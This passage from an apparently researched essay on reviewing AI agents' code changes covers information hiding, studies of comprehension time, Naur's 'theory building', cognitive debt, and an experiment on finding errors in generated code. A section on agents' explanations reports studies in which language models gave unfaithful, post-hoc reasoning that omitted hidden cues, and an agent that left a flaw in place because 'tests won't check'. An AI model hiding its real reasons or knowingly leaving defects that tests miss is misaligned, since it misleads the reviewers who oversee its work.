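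The result suggests that what a reviewer learns matters as well as how much. A reviewer could spend half an hour tracing how the contacts program displays a restored contact and still not know when the program saves. A few minutes studying the counter would be more useful, but only because the open question about Restore is about the counter.

### Information hiding

Information hiding makes partial reading a principle of design, whereas the arguments so far treat it as a compromise. It divides a program into parts so that people who use a part need to know only what it does, and only those who build it need to know how it works. LaToza traces the idea to a 1972 paper by David Parnas. A related idea, design by contract, treats the description of what a part accepts and returns as an agreement that other programmers can rely on without reading the code.

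Programmers rely all the time on code they haven't read, and nobody could write software today if they had to read everything they used. Someone who calls a library's sorting routine, for example, doesn't read it first. LaToza points out that Parnas's example task from 1972, producing an index of rearranged lines of text, now takes only a small amount of code on top of a modern library.

Information hiding could have made the Restore change much easier to review. If the contacts program kept its saving logic in one place and compared the current contacts with the file at the end of each session, Delete and Restore wouldn't need a counter, and a reviewer could judge them without knowing how saving works. The comparison might be slower, but the plan would no longer be scattered. Corritore and Wiedenbeck similarly suggested that programmers may need to know less of a program when it keeps data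 together with the operations on them, because changes can stay inside one part. In their experiment, programmers working on a program in this style opened 50% of the files on average, compared with 56% for those working on a more traditional version.

The contacts program doesn't hide the counter, so every command that changes contacts has to handle it correctly. A reviewer can't rely on a boundary that the program doesn't have. Even a good boundary can fail, and LaToza lists three ways:

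- A hidden detail can still matter, especially for performance. A routine may return the right contacts but take a minute to do it. Programmers call this a leaky abstraction.
- Parts can affect one another through dependencies that their descriptions don't mention.
- According to Hyrum's law, once a part has enough users, somebody will depend on every behaviour it has, whatever its description promises. A change can keep the promise and still break somebody's program.

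The third is awkward for reviewers of agent code, because a diff can show that a routine still does what its description says without showing what relied on behavior the description doesn't mention.

Information hiding also assumes that somebody competent is responsible for the hidden code. Programmers don't read the code inside a well-known library because its developers have worked on it and many people have used it. An agent's new routine has no such history, and a clear name and precise description offer little reassurance if the same agent wrote them. LaToza warns against trusting such code too much, since language models make more mistakes than the developers of established libraries.

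A reviewer can therefore usually skip the code of an established routine that the pull request leaves unchanged, relying on its description and checking only that the agent used it correctly. If the agent wrote the routine, someone has to read it or test it thoroughly before anyone can rely on its description.

LaToza raises the possibility that small teams of experts could build the difficult parts of software as libraries, while other people use language models to write small, short-lived programs that call them. A reviewer would then have very little to read, mostly calls to trusted code. This works only if agents use the libraries. An agent that writes its own version of an existing routine gives the reviewer more code to read and no established reason to trust it.

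## How long it takes to understand code

Reading beyond the diff takes time, and an agent can produce changes faster than a person can read them. Discussions of this problem often start from the claim that programmers spend 58% or 70% of their time understanding code. Both figures come from detailed recordings of programmers at work, but neither measures time spent reading code or comes from a study of code review.

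### Where the 58% and 70% come from

The lower figure is from *Measuring program comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recorded 78 professional developers at two outsourcing companies in China for two weeks. Software on the developers' computers logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in code editors, web browsers and document editors. It grouped actions that came within a second of each other and labelled each group as navigation, editing or comprehension. Comprehension included stepping through a program in a debugger, moving the mouse over a page without clicking, and every pause of between one second and five minutes. The researchers left out meetings and long breaks.

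Comprehension, broadly defined, took up 57.6% of working time. Only about a third of that, 20 percentage points, was spent working out code in an editor. Another 27 points were spent in web browsers and 10 in document editors. Browser time included reading work email and searching for the cause of an error message.

Minelli, Mocci and Lanza reported the higher figure in *I Know What You Did Last Summer* (2015). They used a similar method to study 18 developers, who switched on a recorder while working on their own projects in Pharo, an editor for the language Smalltalk.

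| | Xia and colleagues | Minelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 78 professionals | 7 professionals, 11 students |
| Time recorded | 3,148 hours | 197 hours |
| Where | Editors, browsers, documents | One code editor |
| Comprehension | 58% | 70% |
| Navigation | 24% | 4% |
| Editing | 5% | 5% |
| Other | 13% | 22% |

Xia and colleagues say that the earlier study covered 700 hours, but the earlier study's table lists 197 hours in 738 sessions. Three PhD students accounted for about 86% of those 197 hours, and one of them accounted for more than half of the sessions.

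Pauses longer than a second made up 65.5 points of the 70%. Minelli and colleagues assumed that developers spent these pauses thinking about the program, but they admit that a developer might have been checking a phone instead. On the other hand, they didn't count any time outside the editor as comprehension, although some developers may have been reading documentation there.

The two studies also separated comprehension from navigation differently. Researchers disagree about whether finding your way around a program is part of understanding it. Counting navigation as comprehension reverses the order of the two results, with Xia's developers spending 82% of their time on comprehension and Minelli's 73%.

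The definition of comprehension can make as much difference within a single experiment. In *Developers Ask Reachability Questions*, LaToza and Myers cite a laboratory study in which ten students spent 22% of their time reading code, 16% following dependencies and 13% searching. The slides *investigating data flow reachability questions* give a figure of 52% for comprehension in the same study, roughly the sum of those three activities.

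Editing took only about 5% of the time in both recordings, but this covers only the moments when someone was typing. If a developer stopped for ten seconds to decide what to write next, those seconds counted as comprehension. An agent takes over some of that thinking as well as the typing, so it may save more than the editing time, and these shares can't be used to predict how long people will spend understanding its code. Temkulkiat and colleagues cite the 70% when they suggest that agents' rapid output may increase the time developers need for comprehension. They may be right, but the figure is weak support because it comes mostly from three students' own projects.

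### Questions that take an hour

How long a review takes depends partly on how long the reviewer needs to answer particular questions. LaToza and Myers studied what they call reachability questions, which ask what code could run before or after a given point in a program. An example is "Which code that runs after Restore reads the change counter?"

"Developers Ask Reachability Questions" (LaToza and Myers, 2010) reports on 17 developers at Microsoft, each observed for about 90 minutes while working on real tasks, mostly in code they hadn't written. In nine of the ten longest activities (five of debugging and five of investigating what a change would affect), the developer was mainly trying to answer a reachability question. The longest took 83 minutes, in which a developer tried to work out how a stretch of code altered a particular data structure. Another developer spent 66 minutes finding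 out where an error message came from, and a third spent 51 minutes finding what had caused a program to lock up.

These are extreme cases by design, so they are a poor guide to how long a typical question takes. The sessions also limited how long any one question could take. Some of the 66 minutes were lost because a misconfigured project gave the developer misleading search results. Including the tenth period, which LaToza lists as 24 minutes, the long questions still took 422 minutes, or about 44% of all the time the developers spent on their tasks.

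None of these timings cover code review. One developer did review some code, but LaToza and Myers left that out. The closest evidence on review is their survey of 460 Microsoft developers, who rated 12 questions about code. The most frequent and the hardest was "What are the implications of this change?", which a reviewer also has to ask about a pull request. Half of the developers asked it at least twice a day, and 63% found it at least somewhat hard to answer.

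Developers can also save time by assuming an answer instead of looking for it. In a laboratory experiment with 13 developers, LaToza and Myers traced eight faulty changes to reachability questions. In six of them, the developer had assumed an answer without investigating. One assumed that a routine was fast enough to call more often, but the routine set off a very slow operation elsewhere. The developers could have corrected these assumptions by reading code one to five calls away, but they had no reason to look for it. A short review may therefore mean that the change was simple, or that the reviewer didn't notice a question.

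### How much experience helps

The same 13 developers had already taken part in the best-known comparison of how quickly experienced and less experienced people understand code. In *Program Comprehension as Fact Finding*, LaToza, Garlan and colleagues had them work on two design problems in jEdit, a text editor with about 55,000 lines of code. One problem involved a routine called `getFoldLevel`, which works out how deeply a line is nested and stores the answer in a cache so that the program can reuse it.

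One minute into the task, a developer with more than ten years of industry experience said, "Well this is just updating a cache." Two less experienced developers had read the routine for about 10 and 12 minutes and were still describing it step by step, without having recognised the cache. They were 38 and 51 minutes into the task by then, but the time they spent reading the routine is the fair comparison.

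The experienced developers also wasted less time on irrelevant code. They didn't read fewer routines overall, but none of them opened a routine that two of the others studied for seven minutes each. They apparently guessed from a variable's name and use that the routine wouldn't help.

The three experienced developers didn't finish this problem sooner, however. They worked for between 74 and 95 minutes, while one of the less experienced developers finished in 46 minutes, having removed the troublesome call without finding out why it was there. Two of the experienced developers fixed the underlying design problem, and nobody else did. Experienced reviewers might likewise use the time they save on familiar patterns to look into harder questions, so their reviews might be better but no shorter.

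These results are only suggestive, because the experienced group had three people, one of whom had worked on jEdit in an earlier study. Evidence from larger groups is mixed. Xia and colleagues found that senior developers spent a significantly smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones. But in the Microsoft survey, neither developers with more experience nor those who had worked on their current program for longer found reachability questions easier.

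Experience may help more with recognising a familiar plan than with tracing connections across a large program. Three of the eight faulty changes in the jEdit experiment came from the most experienced participants. Experienced developers may also get harder tasks, which would hide some of their advantage in a survey.

### How fast people read code

The experiments in earlier sections give a rough idea of reading speed, because the researchers limited how long participants could study a program.

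| Experiment | Lines | Minutes | Lines per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennington, short pieces | 15 | 4.5 | 200 |
| Pennington, longer program | 200 | 45 | 267 |
| Fix and colleagues | 135 | 15 | 540 |
| Shaft and Vessey | just over 400 | 15 | about 1,600 |

The professional programmers in Pennington's study read a short program slowly, at 200 lines an hour, and still got about a third of the questions about its purpose wrong. None of the participants in these experiments were looking for defects, though.

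Kaufman and Murali's participants spent longer on the wrong assertions they caught than on the wrong ones they accepted. Reading more slowly may have helped them catch mistakes, or they may have spent some of the extra time confirming mistakes they already suspected. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give people different amounts of time for the same code and count the mistakes they missed.

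The assertions also show that lines per hour is a poor measure of some reviews. A reader who took 97 to 123 seconds on each assertion would judge only about 30 to 37 in an hour. Each assertion was very short, but participants had to understand a function and its description before judging it.

### A day of agent pull requests

Suppose one person has to review ten agent pull requests in a day. Each changes 90 lines, which is the median Pham and Ghaleb found. The reviewer reads every changed line once, at either 200 or 500 lines an hour, and also has to answer one question about the surrounding program for each pull request. The total is:

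```
hours = pull requests × (lines ÷ lines per hour + hours per question)
```

| Time per question | At 200 lines per hour | At 500 lines per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6.2 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 30 minutes | 9.5 hours | 6.8 hours |

Twice as many pull requests take twice as long to review. Of the other assumptions, the time per question matters most. Reading at the slow rate instead of the fast one adds 2.7 hours to the day, while spending 30 minutes on a question about each change adds five hours, so even a fast reader who has to investigate every change can spend most of the day on ten small diffs.

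Thirty minutes is probably too high for an average. Searching for Restore's change counter might take two or three minutes, and many changes don't require a search like that. But the reviewer can't always tell in advance which ones do.

For longer changes, reading takes more time than a 30-minute question. This happens above 100 lines at a reading rate of 200 lines an hour, and above 250 lines at 500 lines an hour. The median also doesn't reflect very large changes. If one of the ten pull requests had 2,000 lines, reading it would take ten hours at the slower rate or four at the faster one, longer than reading the other nine put together.

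### Costs that grow with the change and costs that don't

The calculation treats reading time as proportional to length, which is a reasonable starting point. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* found that the number of lines in a routine correlates strongly with the measures earlier researchers used for comprehension, and may explain some of their results. Vocabulary seems unlikely to make a line of agent code much faster or slower to read than a line of human code, since Temkulkiat and colleagues found that agents and people use a similar mix of basic and advanced Python.

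Code can take a long time to understand because it is long, or because its comments or documents are poor. Xia and colleagues examined 200 sessions in which developers had spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension. Long classes or routines were a cause in 32% of them, missing or inadequate comments in 46%, and missing or unclear documents in 40%. A session could have several causes. One developer spent 30 minutes on a class of more than 2,000 lines while looking for a bug. Another spent over two hours on a description of how to transfer a fund because it was too short and unclear.

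Learning the surrounding system takes additional time, which doesn't depend on the size of the diff. Five of the ten developers Xia and colleagues interviewed said that unfamiliarity with the business a program served made the program harder to understand, a common problem for people who had just joined a project. One newcomer in the study worked 96 hours in two weeks to get to know his project, compared with a median of 37 recorded hours. The researchers removed his data as noise, so their average leaves out a particularly clear case of the time needed to learn a system.

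Suppose a reviewer needs four hours to learn enough about a project to judge its changes. For a single 90-line pull request, that is about nine times the 27 minutes it takes to read the code at the slow rate. Over 100 pull requests, it averages less than two and a half minutes each. A regular reviewer therefore has a large advantage over someone from another team.

Developers need more time after those four hours to keep their knowledge up to date, though. One of the developers LaToza and Myers watched needed several minutes to check code he had written just over a year earlier. He was unsure of some details and thought other people might have changed it. If agents change a project quickly, its reviewers will have to refresh their knowledge more often.

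### Why faster coding doesn't remove these costs

An agent that writes code faster shortens the wait for a change, but it doesn't help the reviewer read faster or understand the rest of the program.

An agent that takes 20 minutes per change can finish 24 changes in an eight-hour day. If each change has 90 lines, a reviewer needs 10.8 hours to read them all at 200 lines an hour, or 4.3 hours at 500, not counting time for questions. If the next version of the agent takes ten minutes per change, both the number of changes and the reading time double.

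This is a problem only if the team uses the extra speed to produce more code, which gives its developers more to review. A team that needs ten changes a day has the same amount to review however quickly the agent writes them, and its developers have more time for review because they spend less time writing.

Faster agents could reduce the amount of reading if they produced shorter changes or left the surrounding program easier to understand, but the reduction would come from the better code rather than their speed.

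### How long people spend on agent code

Public records of pull requests measure reviewing time poorly, because they show when a pull request opened and closed but not when anyone was reading it. Watanabe and colleagues' 13-hour median for Copilot could include overnight hours when nobody was reading. Their median for OpenAI Codex was 72 seconds, in which a person could read four lines at the slow rate or ten at the fast one.

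Kaufman and Murali timed people directly in an experiment, but their participants had no project to explore. Oertel and colleagues timed people looking for errors in code they had written, generated or never seen. Their comparison is more relevant to how unfamiliar agent code is.

A better measure of review would follow people across the diff, the code editor and the browser, as Xia and colleagues did. It would also have to separate reading code from running the program and from writing new instructions to the agent. Otherwise, the result would depend on what the researchers counted as reviewing, as the 58% and 70% figures depend on what earlier researchers counted as comprehension.

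### Could AI explanations save the time?

Reviewers can ask an AI system what a change does or which other code depends on it, instead of working everything out by reading. LaToza notes that developers already use language models this way. This could save the most time on the questions that now take longest to answer. The developers LaToza and Myers observed usually knew exactly what they were looking for, but with their tools they had to search through a lot of irrelevant code to find it.

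How much time an answer saves depends on how quickly the reviewer can check it. If an AI system had told the developer which line produced the error message, he could have opened that line and confirmed the answer in a minute or two instead of searching for 66 minutes. An answer to the 83-minute question would have been harder to check, because the developer wanted to find every place where the code altered the data structure. If the system had listed five places, the developer could easily have checked each one, but would still have had to search for a sixth or trust that the list was complete.

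Both kinds of question come up with Restore. If the reviewer asks whether anything uses the counter to decide whether to save, they can confirm the answer by opening the end-of-session check. If they ask whether a contact from an earlier session can be restored and the AI system says no, the answer is harder to confirm because no single line shows it.

LaToza raises a similar problem of trust. A language model can draft documentation for a developer to correct and approve, or it can answer questions directly from the code. Direct answers can cover questions nobody anticipated, but no developer has approved the answers. Approved documentation is more trustworthy, but it takes time to check and may go out of date.

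Reviewers' impressions aren't a reliable measure of how much time explanations save. LaToza cites a 2022 experiment with an early code-generation tool in which developers felt more productive but weren't significantly faster. Today's tools are far more capable, so that result is a poor guide to how fast developers work with them, but it's a good reason to time people instead of asking them. Reviewers' accuracy matters too, because Kaufman and Murali's experiment suggests that an incomplete explanation can make people overconfident. If an explanation cuts a review from 30 minutes to ten because the reviewer stops looking for problems, it hasn't really saved 20 minutes.

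## What the author knew that the code does not say

The quickest way to learn what the contacts program's change counter is for would be to ask the person who wrote Delete, who could explain in one sentence that the program saves only if the counter isn't zero. But the program runs just as well without that sentence written down, so a later reader may not find it anywhere. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers carry the most important part of any program in their heads, and that a program is in trouble once they leave.

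### Naur's argument

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, objected to the idea that programmers mainly produce text. He thought they mainly build a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. The argument has four steps:

1. The people who build a program acquire a theory of how it handles some part of the world.
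2. The theory lets them explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is the way it is, and work out how to fit in a change.
3. The program's text and documentation don't fully convey the theory.
4. Once the people who hold the theory have gone, the program may still run, but others will find it hard to change well.

In the contacts program, the author of Delete could explain that the counter represents work the user hasn't saved. They could also explain why it is a count instead of a yes or no, perhaps because some commands cancel others. If somebody proposed that Restore should subtract one, the author would probably think immediately of contacts deleted in an earlier session.

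The third step is the most disputed. Naur's reason for it is that fitting in a change depends on noticing how the new demand resembles something the program already does. He believed nobody can write rules for such resemblances, any more than for recognising a face or a tune. With Restore, the programmer has to decide whether bringing a contact back is more like making a change or undoing one.

Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up, even if the program still produced useful results. People notice only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He thought new programmers could learn a theory by working closely with the people who had it, as a student learns a musical instrument, but that rebuilding one from documentation alone was "strictly impossible". He advised a new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem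 afresh.

### The compiler case

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. Group A had written one for a programming language. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly extended version of that language on a different computer, and arranged to start from group A's work. Group A gave group B the full annotated program text, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

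Group B worked out how to add the extensions and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, the proposals did not use facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. Instead, they added patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the original structure. Group A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

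Group B finished its compiler successfully with this help. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without guidance from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that many kinds of additions had made it entirely ineffective.

This is close to code review, with group A as the reviewers. An agent that changes an existing program is in group B's position, and the agent's reviewer can do what group A did only if they know the program about as well as group A knew its own.

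Naur took his cases from his own experience or from people directly involved, and he measured nothing. The compiler case is good evidence that full documentation can fail to convey a design, but it supports less than he claimed, because it doesn't show that the design was impossible to write down. The documentation covered the facilities that group B ignored, so group B may have failed to see which pages mattered. Group A's members also had no trouble putting the relevant knowledge into words once they saw a particular proposal.

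His other case, which has the same limits, concerns a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on the system for years and relied almost entirely on their knowledge of it and the annotated code. Programmers at the sites that used the system had documentation and full guidance but regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders could easily solve.

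Naur's argument is compatible with the maintenance experiments in earlier sections, in which many participants successfully changed programs whose authors they had never met. He didn't deny that outsiders can make a change work. He pointed out that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, but that only some of them fit the program's theory. The others are patches, which cause damage later.

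### Questions about reasons

Working programmers often have trouble finding out why code is the way it is. LaToza and Myers, in *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code* (2010), asked 179 developers at Microsoft which hard-to-answer questions about code they had recently asked. They sorted the 371 replies into 21 categories. The largest was rationale, with 42 reports:

| What the developer wanted to know | Reports |
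|---|---|
| Why the author hadn't chosen some other approach | 15 |
| Why the author had chosen this approach | 14 |
| Whether the author had meant it, slipped up or taken a shortcut | 9 |
| How the code had ever managed to work | 4 |

Rationale still made up only 11% of the replies, and no single question dominated. The replies show which questions came to mind for developers at one company, not how often they ask each one. But rationale also stood out because LaToza and Myers found no research that addressed any of these four questions, whereas they could point to several tools for debugging.

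One developer quoted by LaToza wanted to know why the original developer hadn't used a certain library function, and whether there was "a good reason or just ignorance". Another asked whether some missing checks were "intentional or incidental". The code looks the same either way, but the answer matters. If the author left a check out on purpose, adding it could break something, and if they forgot it, the omission is a bug.

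Programmers often rely on colleagues for information that is missing from the code. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, found through two surveys and 11 interviews that developers put great effort into recovering unwritten knowledge by exploring code and interrupting teammates. The developers then kept what they learned only in their memories, so the next person with the same question had to start again.

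### Who holds the theory of agent code?

When an agent wrote the code, there may be no colleague to ask about it. The blogger cekrem describes programs filling up with "theoretically orphaned implementations", meaning code that nobody has a theory of. Another blogger, Dave (2025), argues in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back* that a language model can't have a theory in Ryle's sense, because people build theories by doing the work, while a model learns only from the text that such work leaves behind. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) concludes that, on Naur's view, the programmer alone is responsible for building and carrying the theory. If the person who prompted the agent didn't do that either, the code was already dead, in Naur's sense, when it was merged.

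The software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts Naur's account but not this conclusion. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, he writes that he usually starts two or three agents at once and compares their work with his own mental model of the system. He rejects about 80% of it after a quick look, reviews the rest carefully, and puts about half of that in a pull request. In his view, the theory belongs to the developer who directs the agents and rejects work that doesn't fit.

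Goedecke's figures are one person's estimate of his own habits. He argues that he would accept most of the agents' output if he had no theory of the program, but his rejection rate is an uncertain sign of whether he has one, since it would also fall if the agents got better. He admits that his model is less detailed than when he typed every line, and replies that every programmer's model leaves out some details, such as how the operating system works. That's true, but the counter in the contacts program isn't hidden from the programmer the way those details are, and it is the kind of detail that a quick look would miss.

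His reply helps an outside reviewer only if the requester works as he does, because the reviewer can then ask the requester about the code, just as they would ask a human author. A requester who typed one sentence and opened the pull request without reading the code can explain the goal but not the counter line.

Goedecke also thinks that agents build theories. Their logs are full of guesses about how a system works and attempts to test them, and when he races agents to find a bug, they sometimes win. This is a fair answer to Dave, because an agent that runs a program to test a guess is doing some of the work, not only absorbing its results. Goedecke also argues, cautiously, that agents must have theories because they make working changes. This argument is weaker, because by Naur's standard someone with no theory can also write a patch that works.

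Even if an agent builds a theory, it soon loses it, because the model keeps no context from one run to the next (*Inference after coding agents*, 2026). Goedecke considers this the bigger problem, since an agent has to start from scratch every time. Contrary to Naur, *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that, as agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where people can inspect, run and verify it. But needing to keep the theory in code doesn't make it possible to keep all of it there. For example, someone can run Restore and see the counter go up without learning whether it should.

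### Asking the agent or reading its log

A reviewer can ask an agent why it did something, which they can't do with an author who has left. How useful the answer is depends partly on whether the original session is still available. If it is, the agent can draw on the files it opened and the alternatives it considered. A new session has only the repository and whatever the first one left behind, so it has to work out why the counter is there as a newcomer to the project would, though very quickly. It may well find the end-of-session check, but it can't remember why an earlier session wrote the line.

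Teams can keep more of what agents produce while working. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) proposes storing these materials in a readable form so that developers can recover the reasoning later. The log of a run is the fullest record because it contains every message, every tool call, and the results.

Logs are long, however. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, studied 400 runs in which four models attempted 100 realistic programming tasks. The models wrote an average of 24,784 tokens of reasoning per run. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is perhaps 18,000 words, far more than most reviewers would read to check a 90-line change. Less than a fifth of the reasoning was checkable claims about the task. The rest was mostly planning, finding files and keeping track of progress. Wang and colleagues also had to use openly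 published models, because commercial models typically hide their full reasoning.

A short record of the reasons would be more practical. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) lists what it could contain, including the goal of the change, the need behind it, the constraints and the alternatives. The agent's description of Restore covers only the goal and part of what the code does. People leave gaps like this too. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) examined 277 changes to agent skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for agents. It found that 76.2% of the messages gave an objective, but only 15.2% explained why the change was necessary.

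### Does the explanation give the real reason?

Suppose the reviewer asks why Restore adds one to the counter, and the agent answers, "Restoring a contact changes the data, so the program needs to save it." The agent could give exactly this answer whether it had read the end-of-session check and worked out the reason before writing the line, or had copied the line from Delete and thought of the reason only when asked.

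*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes an explanation that is plausible to its readers from one that is faithful to the process it describes. In experiments, language models have repeatedly given explanations that were plausible but not faithful. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises two of the best-known experiments. Turpin and colleagues found that models often relied on hidden cues in a question but left them out of their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that newer reasoning models also rarely mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

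The problem also arises without the cues planted in these experiments. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), Arcuschin and colleagues found that models leaning towards "yes" or "no" justified their answers to ordinary questions with arguments that contradicted one another. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) presents evidence that on some tasks a model has settled on its answer before it writes out any reasoning.

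All of this concerns models answering questions, not agents explaining code. The research on agents' pull requests mostly tests something easier, whether the description matches the code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were about as close in meaning to their code changes as people's were, or slightly closer. Gong and colleagues found few obvious mismatches between descriptions and code. Neither result shows whether the agent gave its real reasons.

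Wang and colleagues come closest. In the 188 runs that ended in an incorrect change, they searched the model's reasoning for false claims related to the faults and found at least one in 127 runs. They then replayed each of these runs to just before the agent submitted its work, corrected a single false claim and asked the agent to revise the code. The agent fixed the related fault in 162 of 182 cases (89%).

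This suggests that an agent's working notes are often related to the code it writes, but it doesn't prove that the false claims caused the faults. Telling an agent the correct fact might help it fix a fault even if the claim in its notes hadn't contributed to that fault. The agents also wrote their notes while working, so the result provides little evidence about explanations that an agent gives afterwards.

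One of the runs also shows that a sincere reason can be wrong. An agent added a routine to check some settings and wrote that the program would call the routine automatically when it loaded those settings. But the program automatically checked only the top-level sections of its settings, so it never called the routine and kept accepting invalid values. If a reviewer had asked why the routine would work, a faithful answer would have misled them. Another AI system judged 13.5% of claims about how existing code behaves to be false, compared with 5.5% of claims about what the task required. An explanation of the counter line depends on a claim about how existing code behaves.

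In another run, an agent left a flaw in place because "tests won't check". This reason appeared in the log and would have been very useful to a reviewer, but an agent would be unlikely to put it in a polished description.

For the decision to merge, having a good reason to keep a line usually matters more than how the agent arrived at it. If users can restore contacts from earlier sessions, "the program needs to save the contact" is a good reason to add a line, even if the agent made up that reason afterwards. The reviewer can check the reason by looking at which contacts users can restore.

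The history still matters when a reviewer asks whether something odd was intentional. If a trusted colleague says it was, the reviewer learns that somebody who knows the program has thought about it. The same answer from an agent is much weaker evidence, since the agent might have given it without having considered the question. The record of the agent's actions is probably a better guide than its stated reasons. If the log shows that the agent never opened the file containing the end-of-session check, it can't have based the line on that code, whatever it says later.

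### Cognitive debt

A team that keeps merging changes nobody can explain may eventually be unable to explain the program as a whole. The software engineering researcher Margaret-Anne Storey saw this happen in a course where student teams built software products. By week eight, one team's simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

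Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls this cognitive debt and defines it as the "erosion of shared understanding across a software system over time". The name follows technical debt, the term for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey ties the idea to Naur's theory. She also uses the term intent debt for the lack of any record of a system's goals, constraints and reasons. If Delete's author is still on the team but never wrote down what the counter is for, the team has intent debt but not yet cognitive debt.

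*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines the debt more broadly, as the accumulated gap between what an individual or team understands and what their present or future work requires them to understand. Under this definition, a team that doesn't understand a script it will run once and delete has no debt, because it doesn't need to understand the script. The same script would count under *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026), which defines comprehension debt as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it anybody understands.

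Storey's later definition, in *Cognitive Tours* (2026), covers the "absence or erosion" of shared understanding. This broader definition suits agent code better, because understanding can't erode if nobody ever had it.

### How one unexplained change affects the next

Suppose a reviewer merges Restore without finding out what the counter is for. The immediate harm is at most an unnecessary save. Then somebody asks an agent for a command that undoes the last edit to a contact. The agent finds that Delete and Restore both add one to the counter, so it makes the new command add one too. The next reviewer has two precedents, and one of them, Restore, reverses an earlier command just as the new one does, so the program's rule seems to be that every command adds one.

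Later, a user asks to see how many changes they have made in a session, and an agent displays the counter, which now has two uses. If a maintainer notices the unnecessary saves and makes Restore subtract one, the number on the screen will go down when the user restores a contact. Each change worked when somebody tested it, but together they have made the counter harder to understand. Something like this may have happened to group B's compiler over its ten years.

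The approvals make this worse because, as Osmani points out, code gains engineers' implicit endorsement when they approve it, even if they don't fully understand it. A later reviewer may reasonably assume that whoever approved Restore had checked the counter. Tavantzis and colleagues suggest that the process could reinforce itself, because developers who no longer understand a system have to rely more on AI for decisions they can't judge, but they say this loop still needs investigation.

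Any of these reviewers could have stopped the process by searching for the counter and writing down its purpose. A team can also replace code it doesn't understand, as Naur advised, and this takes much less work with agents. Storey suggests having an agent reimplement a feature with different tests or a new design to help rebuild understanding. But Naur recommended a fresh start because the new team would build a theory while writing the program. If an agent does the rewriting, the team still has to get its theory some other way.

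### How far researchers have measured it

Most of the evidence that cognitive debt accumulates comes from people describing their own work. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, of which 58 were articles by practitioners and 11 came from companies. The writers described being unable to explain code they had merged, spending longer on debugging, and avoiding parts of a system they no longer trusted. One wrote that the knowledge in an AI session is lost when the session ends.

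These accounts show that the problem is familiar, but not how common it is. People who write about AI tools may be unusually enthusiastic or unusually sceptical, and many of the articles responded to a blog post by Storey (2026) that spread the term in February. For reasons like these, Tavantzis and colleagues chose not to count how often each problem came up.

Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, followed people for longer, using 621 diaries that 207 students kept over eight weeks. Ahmad found four ways in which comprehension debt built up, including accepting code as a black box and skipping verification. Some students instead used AI to understand the code better. But the students could only record what they noticed about their own understanding, and people can't easily notice what they have failed to understand.

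Practitioners have proposed indirect measures, such as how long a team takes to recover from a failure or how often it has to undo a change. Both could get worse for many other reasons. Oertel and colleagues say experimental evidence is still scarce, and their own experiment measured what individuals understood within a single session. Tavantzis and colleagues call for research into how the debt accumulates over time.

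One warning sign Storey lists, a change that produces a result the developer didn't expect, could be the basis for such a study. Researchers could ask reviewers to predict what a change will affect, compare the predictions with what happens, and repeat this over many months. If unexplained changes leave later reviewers with a poorer model of the system, predictions should get worse fastest in projects where people merge agent code without working out what it does.

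## Is agent code as unfamiliar as a stranger's code?

If we use maintenance research to predict how people review agent code, we assume that they know as little about that code as about a program they have inherited. This is less likely to be true of a requester, who wrote the prompt and may have watched the agent work. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how well people understand code they produced with AI. Together, they suggest that such code is less familiar to people than code they write themselves, but a good deal more familiar than code they have never seen.

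### Self-written, generated and unseen code

The most direct comparison is an experiment that Oertel and colleagues published in November. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers, all with at least basic knowledge of Java. The three tasks were small, each needing only one routine: removing the last line break from a piece of text, converting percentages to grades, and calculating invoices.

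The experiment used a crossover design, so every participant worked under all three conditions. Participants wrote one routine without AI, produced another with a chatbot, and read the description of a third without writing anything. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which task went with which condition. They told participants at the start that the study was about code quality and efficiency, so nobody had a reason to memorise the code for a test.

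After a participant's two routines passed automated tests, the researchers planted four errors in each and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, which the participant now saw for the first time. The participant then searched all three routines for errors, with the task descriptions on screen but no other help.

| | Self-written | Generated with a chatbot | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
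| Time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Marked lines that were actually correct | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The time per error comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks.

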